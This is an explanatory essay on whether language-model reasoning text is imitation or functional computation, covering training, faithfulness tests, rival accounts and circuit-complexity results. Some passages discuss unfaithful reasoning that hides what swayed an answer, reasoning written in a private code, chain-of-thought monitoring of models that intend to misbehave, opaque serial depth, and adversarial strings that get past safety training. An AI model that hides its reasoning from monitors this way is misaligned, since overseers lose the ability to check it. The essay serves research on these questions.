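# Is the reasoning text of language models imitation of likely text or useful intermediate computation?

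## What reasoning text is and how models come to write it

A language model is a program that continues text. When asked a question, a current model often writes out some working before it answers, which improves its answers. All the words between the question and the final answer are the reasoning text, which researchers usually call the chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example of reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a school math problem, the model has to find how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and "half that much" white fiber. The model restates the problem, works out that half of 2 is 1, and adds the two amounts to get 3. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", goes over the sum again, checks whether "half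 that much" could mean half of something else, rereads the problem, and repeats nearly the same check, getting 3 every time.

The early sentences look like work that the answer needs. The later ones might be real checking, or they might only imitate how people write out their working, which often includes "wait" and "hold on". Reading the text more closely will not settle which. The general question is how much reasoning text is imitation, written because it is probable given the training data, and how much is intermediate computation that the answer depends on. Some of it can be both, which is a large part of why the question is hard.

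### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model produces both its reasoning text and its final answer this way.

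Suppose the text so far ends in "so the white fiber takes", and suppose (to keep the sums easy) that the model puts a probability of 1/2 on "1", 1/4 on "half", 1/8 on "one" and 1/8 on "2". The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log₂ p. That makes 1 bit for "1", 2 bits for "half" and 3 bits for each of the others. Entropy is the average of these surprisals, weighted by probability:

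H = −Σ p log₂ p = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits

Now suppose the text ends in "2 + 1 is indeed", with 97% on "3" and 1% on each of three other tokens. Entropy drops to about 0.24 bits because the next token is nearly certain. The surprisal of "3" is 0.04 bits, and the surprisal of each 1% token is 6.6 bits. The entropy is the same whichever token is drawn, because it is calculated from all the probabilities before the draw.

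"3" is the most predictable token here and also the correct result of an addition, so low surprisal alone does not show that a token plays no part in the computation.

Marjanović and colleagues also report an entropy figure, which is easy to misread because they calculate it from word counts in a finished reasoning text. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, and it falls as mathematics problems get harder because R1 repeats itself more.

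### One pass at a time

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The text enters the bottom layer as numbers, each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and the probabilities for the next token come out at the top. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one set of probabilities. The number of layers is fixed, so the model uses as many layers to predict a trivial next token as a very hard one.

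This limits how many steps can follow one another inside a pass when each step needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting the longest such chain of elementary operations. The bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest model is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the input adds only 20 operations.

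Writing a token lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than a single pass through its layers allows. The token becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer of that pass can use a result that took every layer of the previous one to compute. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. A pass can also look up activations, the internal numbers that the model computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only those from the layers below it, so this lookup can't carry a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. Theorists have proved that, at least for some constructions, the extra tokens expand what a transformer can compute.

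*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning text to the notes of a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they may add one word to the board. They would write down intermediate results so that they could continue after each reset. But they would not write down everything they had worked out, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else could read, so the board would not be a record of their work.

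The claim that models run a fixed number of layers per token has needed a caveat since September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with a technique that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so more computation happens between one written token and the next. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the limit on serial computation between tokens has risen but still exists.

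### Where the words come from

Reasoning text has three sources, and they came into use roughly in the order in which developers now apply them.

The oldest way models come to write reasoning text is through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text by lowering the average surprisal of each next token. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. These included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore much written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so people had not written all of the text.

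A base model will therefore write out reasoning steps whenever they are the probable continuation of the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made them probable by putting eight worked examples before each question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows that 2 cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before it gives the answer. Without further training, the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models.

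Writing out their reasoning helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or more. Smaller models wrote chains of reasoning that Wei and colleagues call "fluent but illogical", and they did worse than when they answered directly. This is a very clear case of imitation, because the small models had learned the style of worked solutions but could not do the working.

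Maxwell Nye and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea, called "scratchpads", in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mainly for programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). By May 2022 another group had shown that simply telling a model to think step by step could be enough to get it to write out intermediate steps. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the later reasoning models as a specialized extension of that trick.

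Models also learn to write reasoning text through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them. The objective is the same as in pretraining, to assign high probability to the given text, but here developers have chosen the text. This objective does not reward reaching the right answer by a different route, and it trains the model to copy a pointless sentence in an example as readily as a crucial one.

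DeepSeek fine-tuned the model twice while developing R1, first on thousands of examples in a conversational style and later on about 800,000, of which some 600,000 contained reasoning. Earlier versions of the model had generated much of this material. The company filtered it heavily, and human annotators corrected some of it. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like habits may come largely from this curation. The "wait" in the robe problem could be there because it helped the model solve problems, or because DeepSeek's staff preferred text that reads that way.

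Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came last. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks whether the final answers are correct, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The first famous model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning text was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning text from users, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Outside researchers therefore have to work mostly on open models.

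R1 is one of those, and DeepSeek-AI published the recipe. The most instructive part is a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for which the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. A solution earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and what stood between the markers did not matter. Each solution then got a score relative to its group:

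A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning text grew much longer.

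The whole solution receives a single score. If a correct solution contains one step that solved the problem and five sentences of hesitation that led nowhere, training reinforces all of it equally. Rewarding correct answers favors helpful text on average over many samples, but it does not directly identify decorative steps, meaning those whose removal would hardly change the answer.

The training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, so it is slightly too strong to say that training rewards only the answer. The penalty keeps the text closer to what was already likely, but only loosely, because DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced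 performance.

Reinforcement learning selects from what a model already writes. According to DeepSeek-AI, its training succeeded because the base model had seen so much written reasoning that it already produced plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then found the good ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but that this may change with scale.

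Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for matching the text it is given, whether or not any answer depends on that text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, almost regardless of the reasoning text that precedes them. None of these three methods rewards the model for accurately describing how it reached its answer.

### Used, valid, faithful

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized what researchers know in Quanta Magazine. Reasoning text improves a model's answers, but it isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and much of it can be removed without harm. Findings like these answer different questions, so they don't contradict one another, although people often treat them as if they do.

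Researchers can ask whether reasoning text is functional, valid or faithful. It is functional if changing it would change the answer or its accuracy. It is valid if it is a correct derivation for the problem. When a model writes in a fixed formal notation, researchers call the text a trace, and a program can check its validity. The text is faithful if, read as English, it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

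Reasoning text can be valid but useless. Wei and colleagues tested a version of their prompt in which the worked reasoning came after the answer. Models generate tokens in order, so this reasoning could not affect the answer, even when it was correct. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The same kind of text had helped a great deal when it came before the answer, so the comparison is also decent early evidence that models use what they have written.

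A model can rely on its reasoning text even when the reasoning is invalid. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model reached a wrong answer, and found that 46% were almost right, apart from a calculator error, a missing step or another small mistake. If a mistake in the middle of a solution carries through to the final answer, the answer depended on the text. Correct answers can also follow invalid reasoning. In a sample of 50 correct answers, two had faulty reasoning and were right by coincidence.

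Text can be valid, and used by later steps, without faithfully describing the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could compute two new numbers at each step and write down only the second. Everything it writes is correct, and its later steps need what it wrote, but the list doesn't show the whole procedure because it leaves out half the numbers computed. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its list, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, is mathematically wrong but still works as the program's memory. These invented examples show that text can be used without being faithful, but not how often this happens in real models.

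Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that researchers studying real models mostly look for inconsistencies in behavior, because the internal process is hard to read directly. One common test adds a hint to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical version, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with a line in front saying that a Stanford professor favors one of the other options. The model sometimes switches to the professor's option. If its reasoning then argues for that option without mentioning the professor, many researchers count the text as unfaithful.

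The paper disputes that verdict, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Either way, the test reveals little about whether the model used its reasoning to reach its answer. The hint may have influenced the argument the model wrote, and the final answer may still have depended on that argument.

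## The imitation hypothesis and the accounts that compete with it

The claim that reasoning text is imitation has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a model writes reasoning text because worked solutions in its training data look like that, and it would give the same answer without most of the text. In the weak form, the likelihood of the text influences much of what the model writes, but the answer still depends on some of it.

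The weak form is hard to reject altogether, because models draw every token from probabilities that they learned from text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that this training makes models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reported the same tendency in o1. It is still unclear how much of the reasoning text the answer depends on, and for which problems.

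The strong form of the imitation hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the fact that models give better answers when they write reasoning text first. Its defenders can reply that a few steps produce all of the improvement and the rest is padding, or that the words hardly matter and the gain comes from the additional forward passes a model gets while writing them. The first reply can be tested by deleting those few steps, which should ruin the answer. The second can be tested by replacing the reasoning with any other text of the same length, which should work too.

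### Imitation as a constraint

Shao and Cheng (2025) state the hypothesis most directly in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*. They argue that an instruction such as "think step by step" constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning. In their account, the instruction makes the model favor patterns from its training data that contain multi-step explanations, and steers it toward text that resembles correct solutions it has seen. It also forces the model to write intermediate tokens before the answer, and each token influences the ones after it.

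Shao and Cheng contrast this with "true reasoning", which they say includes handling abstract symbols whatever their surface form, understanding causes, staying logically consistent, and applying principles to problems with a new structure. In their example, a model might add three-digit numbers correctly by imitating the carrying steps in its training data, but it would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different symbol system because it could not work out the rules from first principles.

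The paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and its argument supports the weak form better than the strong one. Shao and Cheng write the probability of the answer as P(A | Q, instruction, s₁, …, sₖ), where Q is the question and s₁ to sₖ are the steps, so the answer is conditional on the steps. A model that copies the carrying procedure correctly has added the numbers, and it needs the carried digits to do so. Shao and Cheng dispute where the steps come from and how far the skill extends. They expect poor performance on problems unlike those in the training data, but that expectation has held up poorly. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

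### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives a more developed account of what the model does instead of reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He argues that a language model reconstructs a plausible completion word by word, rather than returning an exact stored record as a database does. It can therefore produce new combinations, but it can't guarantee that it will reproduce even an answer it has seen before.

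Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems in Blocks World, a standard test in which a program plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. His group then disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the logic of the problems. GPT-4's performance fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. Changing the names should not affect a system that works from the logic alone.

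GPT-4 predates the models that developers trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning texts. Kambhampati has extended the idea to these newer models, and told Quanta that what they do lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the reasoning text adds material to the model's input that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but it barely matters what the words are.

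He also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning accurately before giving a solution, because doing so is much harder than guessing the solution. He expects a limit on how many steps of a procedure a model can follow, which he calls its inference horizon. This horizon seems to be further out in newer models. That makes approximate retrieval difficult to test, because any failure can be attributed to reaching the horizon and any success to a more distant one.

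Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, offer a way to state the mumbling idea formally. Take a task T. There may be some additional text PA, a "prompt augmentation", for which

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training then teaches the model to write such text for itself. The inequality doesn't require the prompt augmentation to mean anything in English. Kambhampati and colleagues point to the strings that attackers add to prompts to get past a model's safety training, which work although no person could say what they mean. They call the idea speculative. It is also so broad that a page of correct working counts as a prompt augmentation, so only the further claim that the text's meaning is incidental can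 turn out false.

They have several reasons for that claim. Developers usually reward the final answer and ignore the text before it. Models learned from human writing, so a readable chain of steps may imitate "cultural routines" in the training data. *Beyond Semantics* describes the group's maze experiments, in which models trained on traces from unrelated problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

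Another of their arguments concerns the "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers noticed in the reasoning text of R1-Zero. When a person says "aha", they argue, something has changed in the person's mind, whereas after a model writes it, the next forward pass differs from the one before only in having one more token to read. They are right about the forward pass, and it follows that the word itself can't pass on a sudden insight. But the pass that produced "aha" may have given the word a substantial probability because the model's activations had registered a promising step. The architecture alone doesn't settle whether they had.

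Kambhampati and colleagues say in this paper that it is "beyond dispute" that the tokens improve performance, so they are not defending the strong form. They object to treating the text as something a reader can interpret, but not to research into how the tokens help the model. They also exempt tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, because the software has to be able to interpret them. In the terms of the previous section, they accept that reasoning text is functional but deny that anyone can count on it to be valid or faithful.

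### Text as stored state

Levy and colleagues, whose whiteboard analogy and Catalan numbers appeared in the previous section, also separate what the text does from what it means in English. They call their account State over Tokens. In computing, a state is whatever a process has to keep in order to carry on. If Sₖ is all the text after k steps and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding a token to the end. M receives only Sₖ, so anything that carries over from one step to the next has to be in the text. The earlier activations that a model can look up contain nothing it couldn't recompute from the tokens. A person with a notepad is in a different position, because the notepad only supplements their memory.

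A state, like the notes on the whiteboard, may be incomplete and written in a private code. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" could encode something other than its ordinary meaning.

This account seems close to Kambhampati's, but it requires the text to contain something about the problem, because the purpose of a state is to carry results forward. In Kambhampati's view, mumbling can help whether or not it contains anything about the problem. If text from an unrelated problem works equally well in an ordinary model, then the original text was not storing anything that the answer needed.

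Levy and colleagues write that altering the state changes the later computation. This must be true in the sense that the model's input changes, but the answer may stay the same. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which analyzes language models as a kind of Turing machine, adds that later computation may ignore what the model has written. State over Tokens therefore explains where intermediate results must go for the model to use them in later steps, but not how many of the tokens hold such results. It is consistent even with a text that is nine-tenths padding.

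### The content as the computation

The most natural view is that reasoning text helps a model answer because of its content. On this view, when a model writes that half of 2 is 1 and then adds 1 to 2, those sentences are the calculation.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend a careful version of this view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has about forty authors, many from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they want to read reasoning text to catch models that intend to misbehave. They argue that a transformer must use its reasoning text as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, because it has no other way to carry out long chains of dependent steps. They accept that a model could in principle give the tokens its own meanings, but they think pretraining leaves it with a strong "natural language prior", so in practice it tends to use words roughly as people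 do.

If they are right, the same text is often both imitation and useful computation. A model that has to store the result "the white fiber takes 1 bolt" will probably store it in the most ordinary sentence, because it has learned to write and read that sentence. Levy and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a private code might require extra computation or conflict with patterns in the training data, which would make ordinary language easier to use.

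Korbak and colleagues also distinguish necessity from propensity. On some tasks a model can't succeed without writing out its reasoning, and on others it only tends to write it out. Their view is therefore consistent with a lot of idle text on easy problems, such as R1's repeated checks of a one-line sum about bolts of fiber, but it implies that the idle share should shrink as problems get harder.

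Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta in a discussion of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He also rejected the results of a well-known study in which Apple researchers found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck said the results were wrong and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

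Bubeck may well be right about the Apple study, but that study measured whether models reached correct answers. A newer model that gets more answers right could still be writing a great deal of text that it doesn't use. Kambhampati readily grants that the new models achieve remarkable things. Outsiders also can't check Bubeck's description against the proof, because OpenAI published only a summary of the model's reasoning, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

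The complaint about obsolete models is partly justified for other critical findings, though, because much of the evidence that models ignore or don't need their reasoning text comes from small or open models. Every researcher Quanta interviewed acknowledged that such negative findings may not carry over to the newest products. That is a reason to test more capable models, although hidden reasoning text limits how far such tests can go.

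### Activations and extra computation

Another possibility is that the important computation happens in the activations, and the text reports only part of it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, defends this as the default assumption. The alternatives Wang considers are that the visible text carries out the important computation, and that models benefit from more computation whatever form it takes. Wang argues that most experiments can't distinguish these three views, because asking a model to reason in writing simultaneously changes its text, its activations and how much computation it does.

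Wang tried to separate the three by comparing methods that act on each, using equal amounts of computation. Methods that act on activations led by 1.9 percentage points on school math problems. Methods that act on the text led by 2.3 points on questions that require facts from several documents, where the setup included a written search plan as part of the task. Extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. Wang concludes that which of the three matters depends on the kind of problem.

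These margins are small, and comparing methods gives indirect evidence, since a model that answers better when its activations are steered may still rely on its text without steering. The same paper reports a more direct test, in which either the text or a set of activations that Wang had identified as important was damaged. Damaging the activations did more harm on the school problems, by 4.9 points, while damaging the text did more harm on the document questions, by 1.9 points.

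Wang also has a good objection to the account based on computation alone. If every improvement can count as "more computation helped", the account rules nothing out. Its defenders need to predict in advance that an equal amount of meaningless text would help just as much.

### Probable and useful are different things

Disputes about imitation often confuse whether a step was probable with whether the answer depends on it, though either can be true without the other. Suppose a model is asked for 37 × 24 and writes that 37 × 20 = 740, 37 × 4 = 148, and the total is 888. The first two steps could be probable text whether or not the model uses them to reach 888.

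Reasoning text can be both likely and useful. After "37 × 20 =", a capable model will assign "740" a high probability, and the final sum depends on that value. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) argues that written intermediate values generally work this way, storing results for later steps as variables do in a program. Changing a stored value can change the final output.

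Reasoning text can be likely but unused. The model may surround the numbers with phrases such as "now let's add these together", which are typical of textbooks. The same paper reports that removing the tokens that held no results did not lower performance, so such phrases are the best candidates for pure imitation.

An answer can depend on a token that the model gave a low probability. Because the software picks tokens at random, it occasionally picks a poor one. Suppose it picks "750" where the model gave "740" a probability of 98%. If the model continues from 750, it will add 148 and answer 898, which is wrong because of that one token. An unlikely token can also be a good idea that leads to a proof.

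Some reasoning text may be neither likely text nor useful computation. The usual examples come from OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning text sometimes turns into strings such as "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, suggests that some of this could be an accident of reinforcement learning, which rewards any nonsense in a successful solution along with the good steps.

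o3's strange words may not belong in this last group. 1a3orn lists six possible explanations, some of which would make the words useful. They might be a more compact private language, and removing them should then hurt performance badly. They might also help a stuck model move away from its earlier attempts, and removing them would then hurt performance moderately. If they are accidents, removing them should do little or no harm. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* thinks the wording drifted because nothing kept it stable, and asks why an efficient language would repeat the same word several times in a row.

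Some reported nonsense comes from how a model is hosted rather than how it was trained. The researcher Jozdien had found that R1 often wrote illegible reasoning. In that data, 20% of the reasoning texts had an illegibility score of 7 or more, and 42 of those 60 texts led to wrong answers. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, reran the experiment with a different company hosting the model. No text scored above 5, and R1 answered more questions correctly. The first company had probably set the model up badly. Jozdien called the criticism "pretty convincing".

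Whether a word is "unlikely" also depends on the standard of comparison. According to 1a3orn, o3 wrote "marinade" over 8,000 times as often in its reasoning about science puzzles as people do in ordinary text. The word is bizarre by the standards of human writing, but o3 may now assign it a fairly high probability. To measure imitation of human text, researchers need probabilities from a model trained only on such text. The reasoning model's own probabilities measure how strongly it favored each next word.

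### What each account predicts

Four changes to the reasoning text can help distinguish the accounts. Researchers can replace the whole text with reasoning from another problem or with filler tokens. They can edit one step, for example by changing 740 to 750. They can also reword the text so that it keeps its meaning but becomes harder to predict.

The predictions below are for changes made while a trained model is answering, without retraining it. Some come from Wang, who spells out what follows if the reasoning is done by the text or by computation alone, and the rest come from what each account claims. Wang's own account has no row because it differs mostly in its predictions about changes to activations. In every column, the model may do worse simply because it has rarely seen altered text.

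| Account | Swapped for another problem's text | Replaced by filler | Edited at one step | Made harder to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong imitation | Loses only what a few useful steps contributed | The same | Answer rarely changes | Answer rarely changes |
| Weak imitation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, most on hard problems | Answer changes for some steps | Some loss, as the model handles unlikely text less well |
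| Prompt augmentation | Little loss if the new text is an equally good prompt | Little loss if filler is an equally good prompt | Effect unrelated to whether the step is correct | Effect depends on the wording, not the meaning |
| State over Tokens | Large loss if the problem needs stored results | Large loss if the problem needs stored results | Answer changes if the step stored a needed result | Loss if rewording disturbs the model's own code |
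| Content as computation | Large loss | Large loss | Answer follows the edit | Little change while the meaning stays the same |
| Extra computation alone | No loss at equal length | No loss at equal length | No change | No change at equal length |

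## What theory says intermediate tokens can do

Several predictions in the table above depend on whether a problem needs stored results. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem takes, can partly answer that. Theorists have found problems that a transformer almost certainly can't solve in one pass but can solve if it writes enough intermediate tokens. Their proofs work for any kind of token, including zeros and ones, so they bear on functional use but leave open whether the text is readable or faithful.

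### Answering at once

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a longer question makes its circuit larger but not deeper.

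Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) builds on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve any problem outside the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n.

Circuits of this kind can still count, add up long lists of numbers and multiply two long numbers, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Theory therefore gives no reason why a model would have to write down 740 and 148 to compute a product like the earlier 37 × 24. A particular model may still need these steps because it never learned to multiply without them.

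### Tracking five cups

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is keeping track of shuffled objects. Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Given the starting order and the list of swaps, a model has to work out the final order. If it writes down the order after every swap, its text contains something like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
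| (start) | red, blue, green, yellow, white |
| positions 1 and 3 | green, blue, red, yellow, white |
| positions 2 and 5 | green, white, red, yellow, blue |
| positions 3 and 4 | green, white, yellow, red, blue |
| positions 1 and 2 | white, green, yellow, red, blue |
| positions 2 and 4 | white, red, yellow, green, blue |

Each row depends only on the row above and one new swap, which a single pass can easily handle. A thousand swaps would take about 5,000 tokens, and the last would be no harder than the first.

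A model that has to answer immediately can't go down the list like this, but it can work in parallel. It could merge neighboring swaps in pairs, then merge the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the model has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

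Some questions about the cups have a shortcut. Knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the 120 possible orders, and shallow circuits can count the swaps. Finding the full order is harder because it depends on the sequence in which the swaps happen, though there might be a shortcut for that too. Li and colleagues use a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, which implies that a shortcut for five cups would give a shortcut for every problem in NC¹. These are the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the theorem works.

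Li and colleagues show that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup problem at every length in one pass, but a transformer can solve it with a number of written steps proportional to n. (Formally, the task is to decide whether the cups end up in their starting order.) Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P, the seemingly much larger class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

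The condition matters only if the model's internal numbers get more precise as the input grows. Theorists usually allow up to about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. With a constant number of bits, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates, and mathematicians have proved that the cup problem is not in AC⁰.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders learned it well. Other models were trained to predict the same orders but couldn't read them back when answering. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. The benefit therefore came from being able to read the steps, not just from the extra training on them.

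### How many steps buy how much

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number t of tokens it may write before answering. If CoT(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems it can then solve, their main result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can solve in about t operations. SPACE(t + log n) contains those it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. So t written tokens are enough to carry out t operations of a computer, and they can't achieve more than that much memory would allow. For different values of t this gives:

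| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing that needs more than about log n cells of memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the cup problem with its 120 orders, but nothing that needs more than about n cells of memory |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly P |

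The upper limits hold quite generally, given about log n bits of precision. To prove that the steps add these abilities, Merrill and Sabharwal had to idealize the transformer. Its attention, the mechanism for looking up earlier tokens, spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the others. A token can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input instead of the whole. Real models use a smoother form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with this form can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

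A very short reasoning text adds almost nothing in these theorems, and Li and colleagues explain why. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model may write 10 tokens, each 0 or 1. It can then write only 1,024 different texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so shallow circuits could already solve any problem the model solves with those 10 tokens.

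The same paper also gives a direct construction for transformers with more steps. A transformer with T written steps and constant precision can simulate any circuit with T gates. It calculates one gate per token by looking up the two earlier values that the gate needs. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length. The reasoning text in this proof is a list of zeros and ones, each the output of a gate.

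Some of this work is slow to do in text. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. In their constructions, written reasoning calculates intermediate results one by one, while latent reasoning can calculate all the results on the same level at once. Merging 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 merges arranged on 10 levels, so it would take around a thousand written steps or around ten latent ones. In written reasoning, however, the software picks tokens at random, so a model can draw many samples and use them to estimate quantities too hard to calculate exactly, such as the number of solutions to a large set of constraints. Xu and Sato prove that this gives written reasoning an advantage over latent reasoning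 without randomness.

### Opaque serial depth

Classes like TC⁰ describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they are hard to apply to a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose figures for the Gemma 3 models appeared earlier, therefore defined a numerical measure called opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between one point that people can interpret and the next.

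This depth is measured on a circuit that represents the whole computation, with some values marked as interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, those values are the tokens. The depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked value. Each gate may do only something simple, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed function to one. Strictly, the circuit must be the shallowest one that computes the same function with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would count, and elaborate serial reasoning could look shallow.

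Nobody can search through all possible circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the circuit that the model's own design implies, and its depth is an upper bound on the true minimum. They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a fixed function, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
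- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

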